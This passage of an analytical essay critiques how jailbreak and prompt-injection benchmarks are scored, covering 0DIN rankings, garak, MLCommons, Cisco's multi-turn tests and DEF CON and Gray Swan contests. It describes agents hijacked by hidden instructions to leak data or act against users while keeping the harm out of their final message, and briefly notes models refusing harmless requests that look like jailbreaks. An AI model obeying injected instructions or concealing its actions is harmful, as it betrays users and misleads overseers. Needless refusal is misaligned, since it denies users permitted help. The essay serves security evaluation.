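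0DIN's scorecards for single models raise similar problems:

- Grok 4.20 had a rate of 18.9% on its scorecard in May 2026, over 13 scans that averaged 1,643 probes each. The ranking gives it 34% on 1,385 probes. The extra probes can't explain the gap, since Grok's rate would still have been 28% if it had resisted all of them and done equally well on the rest.
- 0DIN's *claude-opus-4-7* scorecard gives an average ASR of 11.26% and an "ASR score" of 7.7%. Dividing its 1,515 successes by its 24,908 probes gives 6.1%. An average that counts short scans as much as long ones could produce a gap like this.
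- 0DIN's *google-gemini-2-5-flash-lite* scorecard shows an ASR of 0.0% and "Low" risk after four probes. A model as weak as GPT-5.4 would have about a 17% chance of resisting four randomly chosen probes.

Across the models 0DIN scans, its library's probes succeed 7.2% of the time on average, which 0DIN sums up as "attackers succeed 7.2% of the time." Every probe came from an attack that had already worked on some model, which would make the figure too high as an estimate for attackers in general. But real attackers can adjust an attack when it fails, which a stored probe can't do, so the figure could also be far too low.

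### Why the average fell

The July 26, 2026 version of 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* gave an average ASR of 18.0% across 22 models. By September 10, the average was 7.2% across 26 models. Both versions listed 1,697 unique probes. The average could have fallen because models became harder to jailbreak, or because 0DIN changed which models it included or how it tested them.

The list of models looks different. July's top five included Meta's Llama 4 Scout at 62% and Llama 4 Maverick at 46%, along with GPT-5.6 at 36% and GPT-5.2 at 34%. None of these four is in September's top five, although any of their July scores would have been high enough. 0DIN must have either removed them or rescored them at 13.5% or less.

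Removing these four models would have cut July's average to about 12%. If the other 18 had kept their scores and eight new models had joined without failing any probes, the average would have been 8.3%. That is still above 7.2%, so some of the other 18 must also have left or received lower scores.

Old scans may have expired. 0DIN ranks families on the last six months of data, and it may apply the same limit to models. The total number of scans fell from 48 to 43 between July 26 and the July 21 version of 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings*, even though GPT-5.6 had been added. In the same five days, Alibaba's Qwen fell from third place among families to outside the top five. Expiry could account for the two Llama models and GPT-5.2, but not easily for GPT-5.6, whose score was less than two months old in September.

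The models themselves may have improved. The two that appear near the top of both versions, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, had exactly the same counts in July and September. New scans would be unlikely to reproduce both counts exactly, so 0DIN probably carried the old results forward, in which case they can't show whether either model changed. Meta has released the weights of Llama 4 Scout, so a large fall in its score would more likely come from the test, or from filters added by the company hosting the model, than from the model itself.

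0DIN may also have changed its detectors, the programs that judge whether a response is harmful. A stricter detector would lower the score of every model 0DIN rescanned and leave old results unchanged, which fits the unchanged counts for GPT-5.4 and Grok. Unreliable judging is a known problem in scanners, and *When Scanners Lie* (2026) proposes a way to quantify it. But the ranking doesn't list detector versions, so readers can't test this explanation.

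The published figures also don't show whether the probes stayed the same. 0DIN could have retired some and added an equal number of new ones, leaving the total at 1,697. The figures do show that the drop to 7.2% wasn't caused only by adding safer models, but not whether it came from better safeguards or changes in the test. The drop is therefore very weak evidence that models became more robust.

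### The model an attack was developed on

Someone adjusted each attack in the shared set of probes until it worked on a particular model, so it will usually work better on that model than on others. If the set contains more attacks developed on one model than on another, the models' scores will differ even when they are equally vulnerable and face the same attacks.

In an invented example, researchers developed 120 probes, 100 on model A and 20 on model B. Each probe always works on the model it was developed on, and 20% of each group also work on the other model.

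| | Successes among A's 100 probes | Successes among B's 20 probes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 4 | 104 of 120, or 87% |
| Model B | 20 | 20 | 40 of 120, or 33% |

The two models in this example are defined to be equally vulnerable. Every attack developed on one model works on that model, and a fifth of them also work on the other. Model A scores about 53 points worse only because more people looked for attacks on it. It may have been more popular, or the bounty may have paid for more kinds of attack on it.

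In general, if *s* is the share of probes that researchers developed on a model and *t* is the share of other probes that transfer to it, then

ASR = *s* + *t*(1 − *s*).

For model A, *s* is 100/120 and *t* is 0.2, which gives the 87% in the table. The bias disappears if every attack transfers, because *t* is then 1 and *s* no longer matters. It is largest when attacks transfer poorly. If a new model C were as vulnerable as A and B but nobody had attacked it yet, its *s* would be zero and its ASR would be 20%, so it would look like the safest of the three.

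Repairs can reverse the bias. Suppose A's vendor, notified by 0DIN, blocks 90 of the 100 attacks developed on A. A's ASR falls to 14 out of 120, or 12%, and B now looks almost three times as vulnerable. A's users are safer from those 90 attacks, but the vendor may have blocked only the attacks it learned about, and the lower score can't show how A would do against new attacks.

Real attacks don't always work, even on the model they were developed on. 0DIN's reward threshold also selects for attacks that scored well when first tested, sometimes on the best of several runs, so their success rate will tend to drop when the scanner repeats them. Both effects would make the bias smaller than in the example. 0DIN's preference for jailbreaks that work on several models should also raise *t*.

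It is unclear how much the bias affects 0DIN's ranking. The bounty's narrower scope for Claude models may have helped their scores, such as the 5.5% average ASR on 0DIN's *claude 4 6 opus* scorecard. The bias is a less likely explanation for Grok's high ASR. 0DIN doesn't pay for a jailbreak that works only on Grok, so researchers have had little reason to tune attacks to it, yet it still failed about a third of the probes. Grok is probably easier to jailbreak than most of the models in the ranking. For GPT-5.4, the bias and a real weakness would have the same effect on the score.

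Other rankings can help only if they use different attacks. One undated version of the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5, which sells application security, put GPT-5.4 fourth from the top for security. F5 compared different models by a different method, so neither ranking refutes the other, but the disagreement is a good reason not to rely on either alone. Agreement could also be misleading, because two scanners that both contain 0DIN's attacks will tend to agree whether or not those attacks are representative. 0DIN's *Probes* page offers packs of its attacks for garak and similar tools, and its *Product Updates* announced in June 2026 that its feed was available inside PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming software.

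### What a fixed set of probes measures well

A fixed set is much better for comparing a model with its own past than with other models. Bias from development still affects the score, but it stays the same between scans, so a change must come from the model, its settings, the judge or chance. 0DIN's results seem stable enough for comparisons over time. Its *openai-gpt-5-0-mini* scorecard gave GPT-5 mini a rate of 17.39% over 22 reports in March 2026, and *openai-gpt-5-mini* gave it 17.41% over 48 reports in June. If the June figures include the March ones, the 26 newer reports alone had a rate of 17.42%. Chance therefore has very little effect on a total of this size, although the score may still be biased.

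The comparison is most useful when it covers individual probes. If an update blocks 40 attacks that used to work and lets through 40 that used to fail, the ASR stays the same, but the vendor has 40 repairs to confirm and 40 regressions to investigate. This comparison is the main use that 0DIN recommends to companies running AI products. 0DIN advises them to scan before launch and then on a schedule.

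A fixed set also measures exposure to known attacks, which matters because many attackers copy methods instead of inventing them, and 0DIN itself released a collection of its public disclosures in May 2026. But vendors can train their models on the same collection, so a better score on those probes may not carry over to others. In its documentation, 0DIN describes ASR as a relative measure and warns that a low ASR doesn't guarantee security against all attacks. The form of the attack can also change the ranking. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models from leading developers with single prompts and with longer conversations, and the combined results ranked the models differently than either kind of test did alone.

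0DIN could fix several of the ranking's problems with information it already has. Its *Reports* catalogue lists each finding's primary affected model, its release date, the number of models affected and whether the scanner has a probe for it. 0DIN's free plan includes this kind of information, but only paying customers can see the prompts and responses. The primary affected model may not always be the one the researcher worked on, so it would be better to ask researchers which model they used.

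With that label, 0DIN could score each model only on attacks developed on other vendors' models. In the invented example, A would fail 4 of the 20 probes developed on B, and B would fail 20 of the 100 developed on A. Both would score 20%, as two equally vulnerable models should. Excluding attacks developed on any of the vendor's models is safer than excluding only those developed on the model being scored, because an attack tuned to GPT-5.2 may work unusually well on GPT-5.4.

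Dates for probes and scans would show which probes are older than a model, and so can't have been developed on it, and which ones its vendor has had time to defend against. They would also show how old each score is. To compare models, 0DIN could report results on the probes run on all of them, alongside the full totals. Confidence intervals should be calculated with all versions of one finding as a single unit, since counting them separately makes the ranking look more precise than it is.

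## How scanners and standard attack sets choose their probes

0DIN's probes come from attacks that bounty hunters submit and its staff accept. Other testers build their attack sets from published research, online collections or their own work. This gives them more control over what a set contains, but they must decide how much each kind of attack counts towards a model's score.

### How garak tests a model

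According to the current documentation of garak, NVIDIA's open-source scanner, a test has these parts:

1. A *generator* connects garak to the target, either a model on the tester's own machine or one that a company offers online.
2. *Probes* send prompts designed to make the target fail. Optional *buffs* change the prompts first, for example by paraphrasing or translating them.
3. *Detectors* check each response for the failure that the probe is trying to cause.
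4. *Evaluators* turn the detectors' verdicts into scores.

According to *garak* (2024), the scanner can test any dialogue system, not only a bare model, so a company can run it on a finished chatbot with all its filters in place.

The tester also chooses how many responses to collect for each prompt. Suppose a probe has 20 prompts and the tester collects five responses to each. If 12 of the 100 responses fail, the pass rate is 88% and the ASR is 12%. Collecting more responses makes this estimate steadier but doesn't push it up, because garak counts each failed response rather than counting a prompt as failed if any of its five responses fails. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that an ASR belongs to one session and may not reproduce, and suggests using several runs to set a benchmark value.

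Most detectors use a classifier or look for keywords, according to garak's user guide. Separate detectors for each kind of failure are useful because general content-safety classifiers are rarely trained to recognise things like malware or hidden codes that interfere with a user's terminal. But this also means that different probes are scored by different detectors, with different error rates.

In the same guide, garak's developers answer "No" to whether its results are scientifically valid. A higher pass rate on one probe is better than a lower one, but comparing scores from different probes is meaningless. An average over the whole library wouldn't be a jailbreak score either. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counted 33 categories of probe, most with one to five probes, and treated 11 of those categories as suitable for comparison with tests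 of ordinary competence.

To show whether a pass rate is good, garak compares it with the rates of a reference group of models. garak's *Calibration* page gives the rules for this group, which should contain recent models of various sizes, with no more than two from any provider. For each pair of probe and detector, garak calculates

Z = (target's pass rate − average pass rate of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

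A Z-score of +1 means that the target scored one standard deviation above the reference models' average. If the reference models average 40% on a probe with a standard deviation of 20 points, a target that passes 60% of the time gets +1. If they average 95% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a target that passes 85% of the time gets −2. A buyer who looked only at Z-scores would prefer the first result, even though that target fails 40% of the time and the second fails 15%, so it is important to read the pass rate as well.

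The Z-score corrects for how hard a probe is, but it depends on which models are in the reference group. The developers prefer open-weight models, which are easier for them to test, so an "average" score mainly means average for open models. When they update the group, a model's Z-score can change even if its responses don't.

Microsoft's PyRIT is more a toolkit than a fixed test. Users pick the goals, attacks and judges, and can have a second model rewrite an attack each time the target refuses. This makes PyRIT better suited to adaptive attacks, but two teams that "tested with PyRIT" may have run completely different tests.

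### How much each family of attacks counts

A probe library can contain many versions of one kind of attack and only a few of another. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) tested six models with 35 garak probes in seven categories. One category, a well-known style of role-play, supplied 17 of the 35. That style would make up 49% of a plain average over probes but only 14% of an average over categories.

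The choice of probes can reverse a ranking. For example, a hypothetical scanner might have 90 prompts that hide a request in an encoding and 10 that use role-play.

| | Encoding prompts failed | Role-play prompts failed | ASR over all 100 prompts | Average of the two families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 of 90 (10%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 17% | 45% |
| Model B | 27 of 90 (30%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 28% | 20% |

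Model A looks safer than model B if every prompt counts equally, but weighting every family equally reverses the ranking. In this example, A looks safer only if encoding gets more than 78% of the weight. The scanner gives it 90%, perhaps only because software can easily generate encoded prompts.

Averaging by family has drawbacks too. It gives each role-play prompt nine times the weight of an encoding prompt. With only ten role-play prompts, the 95% interval for A's 80% runs from about 49% to 94%, so chance affects A's family average about twice as much as its pooled score. The average also depends on what counts as a family. Splitting encoding into three families would again give encoding most of the weight (75%).

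The right weights depend on what the score is for. To estimate how often a model fails against the attacks it receives, a tester should weight each family by how often attackers use it. If the concern is a determined attacker who will find the best method, the highest failure rate in any one family is more relevant than any average. That rate is 80% for A and 30% for B, so B is safer against such an attacker.

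### The MLCommons resilience gap

MLCommons, a nonprofit whose members come from companies and universities, runs a jailbreak benchmark as part of its AILuminate series of safety tests. Its main result compares a model's responses to the same harmful requests with and without an attack:

resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack.

A model that responds safely to 90% of plain requests and 70% of attacked ones has a gap of 20 points.

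In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) reported results from version 0.5. They tested 39 open-weight models on 1,200 requests and applied every attack to every request. The average safe-response rate fell 19.8 points under attack, from 79.9% to 60.1%, and every model did worse.

The two strongest attacks had a large effect on the overall score, while the weakest had almost none. Since every attack counted equally, adding weak ones reduced the gap. If five attacks each lower the safe-response rate by 40 points and fifteen others each lower it by 10, the gap is 17.5 points. Without the fifteen weak attacks, the gap for the same models would be 40 points. Goel and colleagues concluded that the results depend critically on the choice of attacks.

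MLCommons devoted its next version, 0.7, to that choice. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) argue that well-publicised styles such as role-play dominate informal attack collections. When a collection changes, it is hard to tell whether a model has improved or was just tested on different attacks. They sort attacks by how they work, with rules that assign each one to exactly one type, so that a benchmark can include attacks of every type.

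This system makes gaps in coverage visible, but publicity still affects which attacks are included. The researchers searched papers and practitioners' lists, and a special rule admits attacks that attract major press coverage or spread quickly among practitioners. Methods that attackers keep to themselves are missing. MLCommons released no scores with version 0.7 because it hadn't measured how reliable its judge was on each type of attack. It warned that a judge's overall accuracy can hide systematic blind spots (MLCommons, 2026).

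The latest version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, came out in October 2026. It covers eight open-weight models, 264 requests in 11 categories of harm, and 11 attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% on plain requests to 18.7% under attack, an average gap of 7.6 points. The three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer had an average gap of about 21 points. If the overall average weights all eight models equally, the average gap for the five larger models must have been roughly zero.

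MLCommons changed the models, requests, attacks and judge between versions, so the fall in the gap from 19.8 to 7.6 points doesn't show that models became harder to jailbreak. For version 1.0, it ran about 12,000 requests on 12 models and kept those that at least two models answered unsafely, giving priority to the ones that most models handled safely. This selection leaves room for an attack to lower safety, since a request that every model already answers can't show a loss of safety. It also means that the version 1.0 gap doesn't describe harmful requests in general.

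MLCommons chose the attacks' settings by trying different ones on about 15 practice requests and three models, then keeping those with the highest ASR. One of the three, a small model in Alibaba's Qwen family, was also one of the eight models benchmarked, and a nearly identical model had helped write one of the attacks. This is an example of the problem described earlier, in which a model does worse on attacks developed against it. MLCommons disclosed the overlap and calculated that removing that one attack wouldn't change the model's grade, but the calculation doesn't account for the choice of settings for the other ten.

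Three of the larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may be robust, they may have failed to understand the altered requests, or they may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside it is harmless. One way to find out would be to put harmless requests inside the same attacks. A model that refused those too would be responding to the form of the attack instead of the harm, and its users would get needless refusals.

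### How judge errors change the gap

Goel and colleagues compared five candidate judges on 921 labelled items, altered with each of the benchmark's attacks. The last column below applies the formula for judge errors from the first section to a model whose true rate of harmful responses is 20%.

| Candidate judge | Harmful responses missed | Safe responses marked harmful | Measured rate if the true rate is 20% |
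|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 17.1% | 29.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 4% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 78% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 23% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 27% |

The same model could therefore score anywhere from 4% to 78%. Goel and colleagues chose the first judge because it had the best balance of errors and rarely made the mistake they considered worse, missing a harmful response. They acknowledged that its accuracy wouldn't be acceptable for version 1.0. The fourth judge's score would be closest to the true rate of 20%, but only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out at that rate.

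Using the same judge for both halves of the test doesn't remove these errors. If the judge's error rates were the same in both halves, the measured gap would be smaller than the true one. The chosen judge marks 82.9% of harmful responses and 29.7% of safe ones as harmful, a difference of 53 points, so the measured gap would be 53% of the true gap.

But the judge's error rates can't have been the same in both halves. It marked only 20.1% of all responses to plain requests as harmful, and a false positive rate of 29.7% would have produced a higher figure even if every response had been safe. Either the labelled set was harder to judge than real responses, or the judge wrongly marked a smaller share of safe responses as harmful when there was no attack. In a separate test with images, a version of the same judge wrongly marked just 9.0% of safe responses to plain requests, which gives some support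 to the second explanation.

A model that never gave a harmful response would still show a 20-point gap if the judge's false positive rate rose from 10% on plain requests to 30% on attacked ones. The 19.8-point average probably includes real failures, since many of these attacks are known to work. It is unclear how much of it comes from the judge's errors, but measuring the judge's error rates separately for plain and attacked requests would largely settle the question.

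In version 1.0, MLCommons found that its judges still tended to mark safe responses as unsafe and that their error rate was above its target. It is therefore withholding each model's results by type of harm until it can publish them with margins of error.

### Single prompts and conversations

MLCommons tests only open-weight models and limits each attack to a single prompt. Conley and Chang, who work for Cisco, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model faced the same 2,006 single prompts. The models also faced a total of 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns of conversation, by rephrasing a refused request or building up to it gradually. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if buyers believe that developers' own safety scores understate the risk.

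These are nine of the 15 results, ordered by the single-prompt rate:

| Model | ASR, single prompts | ASR, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
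| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was the fourth most vulnerable of the 15 models to single prompts but the least vulnerable in conversation. GPT-5.4 was among the least vulnerable to single prompts but the sixth most vulnerable in conversation. A buyer who saw only one set of results would therefore have ranked the two models in the opposite order from a buyer who saw only the other.

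These differences are much too large to be chance, but the number of turns may not explain all of them. An attacker in a conversation can always open with the best single prompt, so conversations should be at least as effective as single prompts if everything else is equal. But all three Nova models had much lower rates in conversation, so the two tests must have differed in something else, most likely the requests or the attack methods.

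The success rate also depends on whether one counts attacks or conversations. Conley and Chang counted attacks, and their conversations contained an average of about 4.8 attacks. If every attack on GPT-5.4 had an independent 24.7% chance of success, about 74% of conversations would include at least one success. Attacks within a conversation are surely not independent, so the real share could be quite different, but it would be more relevant than the per-attack rate to someone worried about a persistent attacker.

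The dependence also makes the estimates less certain. Each model faced about 466 attacks but only about 97 conversations. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4 is roughly ±4 points if each attack counts as an independent trial, and ±9 points if each conversation does. With the wider interval, the lower-scoring models, most of which score between 11% and 16%, are too close to rank.

The comparison between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast is more convincing, because they are the same model and took the same tests. With reasoning on, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers, the score was 45 points lower in conversation and 10 points lower on single prompts. A score reported without such settings could be badly wrong for a customer who uses different ones.

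The absolute rates are less informative. Cisco's team deliberately included prompts with high success rates, and Conley and Chang used the success labels in the data without rechecking them or reporting the judge's error rate. They also pooled results by number of attempts, so methods with more prompts count for more. For each of the five strategies they analysed, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was at least 79 points, while average success rates differed by only about 10 points between strategies. The choice of strategies could therefore reorder the models considerably with little effect on the overall average.

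### Why published attacks lose their force

Because developers can train their models on published attacks, the success rate of these attacks can fall even if the models get no better at recognizing the harmful requests inside them. Suppose a scanner has 100 published attacks and 40 of them work on a model. The developer trains the next version on the exact text of all 100, and only five still work. A tester then rewords the attacks without changing their methods, and 35 of the new versions succeed. The success rate on the published attacks fell by 35 points, but only five of those points carried over to new wording, and the other 30 came from training on the exact text.

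MLCommons has sometimes been unable to reproduce the success rates reported in the papers that introduced the attacks it uses. One reason it gives is that some attacks are several years old, and the models of the time may have been more susceptible. But the papers also used looser or different definitions of success, and some attacks were tuned to a single model and transfer poorly to others, so the lower rates are only weak evidence about how quickly patching takes effect.

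Training on public probes also weakens calibration. If every developer trains on the same probes, garak's reference models will all pass them, and a good result will no longer distinguish a robust model from one that was trained to pass those probes.

MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret to make it harder to train on the test. Authorised auditors can inspect the prompts, but outsiders can't. The protection is also incomplete, because the plain requests come from a public practice set and the attacks use known techniques.

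Another approach is to write new attacks for every test. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) warn that developers may over-optimise for fixed benchmarks, which creates a false sense of security. They trained a small model to write its own attacks, using goals from garak but not its prompts. As measured by garak's detectors, the trained model was more effective than the untrained version, including on goals it hadn't seen in training. New attacks avoid the problem of over-optimising for a fixed set, but if each model faces different attacks, part of any difference in scores may come from the attacks.

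A scanner could get some of the benefits of both by running its published probes alongside newly reworded versions, giving every model the same new set, and reporting the two rates separately. A model that resists the old wording but not the new has mostly learned to resist the published probes. The reworded set would need replacing after each release, since models can learn it too once developers have seen it.

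## Public contests from DEF CON to the Gray Swan Arena

Contestants in a public red-teaming event can revise an attack when a model refuses, while a scanner's stored probes are fixed. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends contests partly for this reason, since models increasingly resist known static attacks. But contestants also choose which models to attack and when to give up, and the prize rules influence both choices.

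### DEF CON 2023

In August 2023, 2,244 people attacked language models at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) called it the first public event of its kind. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each contestant had 50 minutes to attempt any of 21 challenges, and seven judges scored the submissions (*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*).

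Many of the challenges asked contestants to get a model to make an ordinary mistake rather than bypass a safeguard, so they weren't jailbreaks. One required wrong arithmetic, and another required the model to describe an invented place as real. These mistakes were also the easiest to produce. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives success rates of 76% for faulty maths and 61% for invented geography, compared with 45% for legal misinformation.

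The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 accepted submissions. They give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, although 2,702 is 42.3% of 6,384. Contestants submitted only the conversations they thought had succeeded, so either figure measures how often the judges agreed with them and is not an ASR. Dividing accepted submissions by all conversations gives 15.5%, which is closer to an ASR but depends on which challenges people chose. The most popular challenge, getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, drew 2,350 conversations, and the least popular drew 191.

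Researchers at Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, said that public red teaming is not a catchall or a substitute for other measures. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) notes, for example, that the event covered only text models. Contestants had 50 minutes each, so they also couldn't show what a persistent attacker would achieve. The time limit may have helped spread the successes widely, though, as the three winners had only 58 accepted submissions between them, or about 2% of the total. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes how DEF CON's 2024 event changed its focus from one-off prompts that worked on several models to the process of reporting flaws in a single model.

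### The 2025 agent contest

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, held its first contest in September and October 2024. In *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*, Dziemian (2024) invited people to jailbreak as many models as possible, as quickly as possible. The contest tested whether models would give harmful answers to a user. Gray Swan counted 631 participants and about 100,000 attempts on 25 models, for $40,000 in prizes. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that, according to chief executive Matt Fredrikson, contestants often jailbroke open models from Chinese labs within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

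From March 8 to April 6, 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a much larger contest on AI agents, which can act through tools such as a calendar or a customer database. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Prizes totaled $171,800. The sponsors included the UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

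The scenarios covered two kinds of attack. In a direct attack, the user tries to make the agent break its operator's rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads while working for someone else, such as an event listing or a log file. This differs from a jailbreak because the attacker is trying to hijack the agent, and the user is the victim.

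| Violation | ASR, all attacks | ASR, direct attacks | ASR, indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 12.7% | 5.7% | 27.1% |
| Leaking confidential information | 17.1% | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 15.9% | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 8.9% | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Adopting a forbidden objective | 7.0% | 7.0% | not tested |

Direct attacks that aimed for prohibited content are the most similar to jailbreaks. However, the agent's instructions determined what was prohibited, and some of the goals were harmless, such as getting an agent to write in French. Indirect attacks succeeded much more often, but they used different scenarios, so some of the gap may come from easier goals.

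Gray Swan (2025) ranked the models by successful jailbreaks per chat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on did best, at 1.47%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did worst, at 6.49%. The public ranking is incomplete because the developers of seven of the 22 models asked for them to stay anonymous.

Gray Swan's figures add up to 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 chats, or 3.5%. Zou and colleagues' overall figure of 12.7% must be a different measure, since even direct attacks have a rate above 3.5% in their table. It may be an average over scenarios, which would be higher than the pooled rate because hard scenarios take up most of the attempts. For example, if attacks succeed half the time in one scenario and 1% of the time in another, a contestant who stops after one success in each will need about two attempts in the first and 100 in the second. The pooled rate is then two successes in 102 attempts,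 or about 2%, while the average of the two scenarios' rates is 25.5%.

Software did most of the judging. Depending on the scenario, it used a program that checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, a vote by three language models on the conversation, or both. Contestants could appeal a rejection, first to a stronger model and then to staff at the UK AISI. Appeals recovered some successes that the judges had missed, but nobody had a reason to appeal an attack that the judges had wrongly accepted. Zou and colleagues found several wrongly accepted attacks when they read some of the submissions. For example, one contestant passed the French test by getting the agent to repeat a single word that looks much the same in English. Such errors make the count of successes too high, though it's unclear by how much.

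### The contest on hijacking

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a three-week contest that Gray Swan held in late 2025. The contest covered only indirect prompt injection, so it provides no evidence about harmful answers to a user. 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios, where the agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The results for each model exclude four pilot scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message.

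Contestants could see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions. Of these submissions, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. The earlier contest's figures were very close, at 3.5% and 12.7%, so its 12.7% may well be a rate per submission rather than an average over scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues report both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate per attempt, at 0.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. Contestants broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini in all 37. Gemini therefore looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus by success rate per attempt, but only about three times as vulnerable by share of scenarios broken.

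The share of scenarios broken can only rise as people keep trying, so it depends on the size of the contest. In the 2025 agent contest, which had almost seven times as many attempts, it reached 100% for every model, so it couldn't distinguish between them. The success rate per attempt avoids this problem but doesn't show how the failures are spread across scenarios. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, only about seven scenarios would have remained unbroken, but 24 did. Opus was therefore probably much weaker in some scenarios than in others, unless contestants made few attempts at the ones they didn't break.

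The concealment rule also roughly doubles the measured gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message passed the judge in about half of those cases. Opus's final message passed in 24% of such cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Without the rule, Gemini would appear about eight times as vulnerable as Opus instead of 17 times.

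Real attackers would usually do worse than these contestants, who could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger. Gray Swan also asked vendors to turn off the filters that some run by default. But contestants had only one turn to hijack the agent, so the rates don't measure attacks that build up over several turns.

Gray Swan didn't test all the models under the same conditions, either. It turned off reasoning for most of them but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Moonshot's Kimi K2. It also left three models that can't process images out of the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini did worst, with an ASR of 16.2%. Gemini would still have come last without those scenarios, but by a much smaller margin.

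### How contest rules shape the data

The main leaderboard of the 2025 agent contest ranked people by unique successes. The top five all finished with 924, the number of possible pairings of 44 scenarios with 21 models, so they had probably broken every pairing that counted, and speed decided their order. These rules rewarded contestants for reusing a working attack on another model or scenario, but not for finding a second way to break the same one. The data are therefore good for finding attacks that transfer but poor for estimating how many different weaknesses a model has.

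Because each combination counted only once, contestants also put more effort into the harder models, so the low success rates for Claude models can't be due to a lack of attempts. Contestants made 118,905 attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning but only 57,382 on Llama 3.1 405B, where an attempt was almost four times as likely to succeed.

Other prizes gave contestants different incentives. Gray Swan also paid people for being the first to break a combination, and the fourth-place contestant won $9,262 in total, more than the overall winner's $7,332. A prize for coming first encourages people to start with methods they already know. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest that gave bonus points both for early solutions and for solving levels that few teams had solved, which gave contestants a reason to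 keep working on the strongest defences. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* describes small prizes for interesting attacks instead of fast ones. Those prizes should produce more varied attacks, but a success rate from such a contest would be hard to interpret.

Timing also affects the rates. Gray Swan released the 2025 scenarios in four weekly waves and added OpenAI's o3 near the end, when contestants had weeks of practice and a stock of working attacks. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated o3's ASR, which was 2.5% over only 13,958 attempts.

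Both contests hid the models' names, which kept people from choosing targets by reputation. In the hijacking contest, each contestant saw a different set of random names, so the model at the top of the list was random too. Most models in that contest attracted 130 to 160 people, and those that attracted more didn't have clearly higher attack success rates.

The results depend heavily on what a few dozen people knew and tried. In the hijacking contest, the 50 most active of the 464 contestants made about 88% of the attempts and had a similar share of the successes. In the 2025 agent contest, ten people won 31% of the prize money and had at least 14% of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the ASR in tool-use scenarios, but an interval that narrow requires treating every attempt as independent. Resampling whole contestants instead of single attempts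 would give a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

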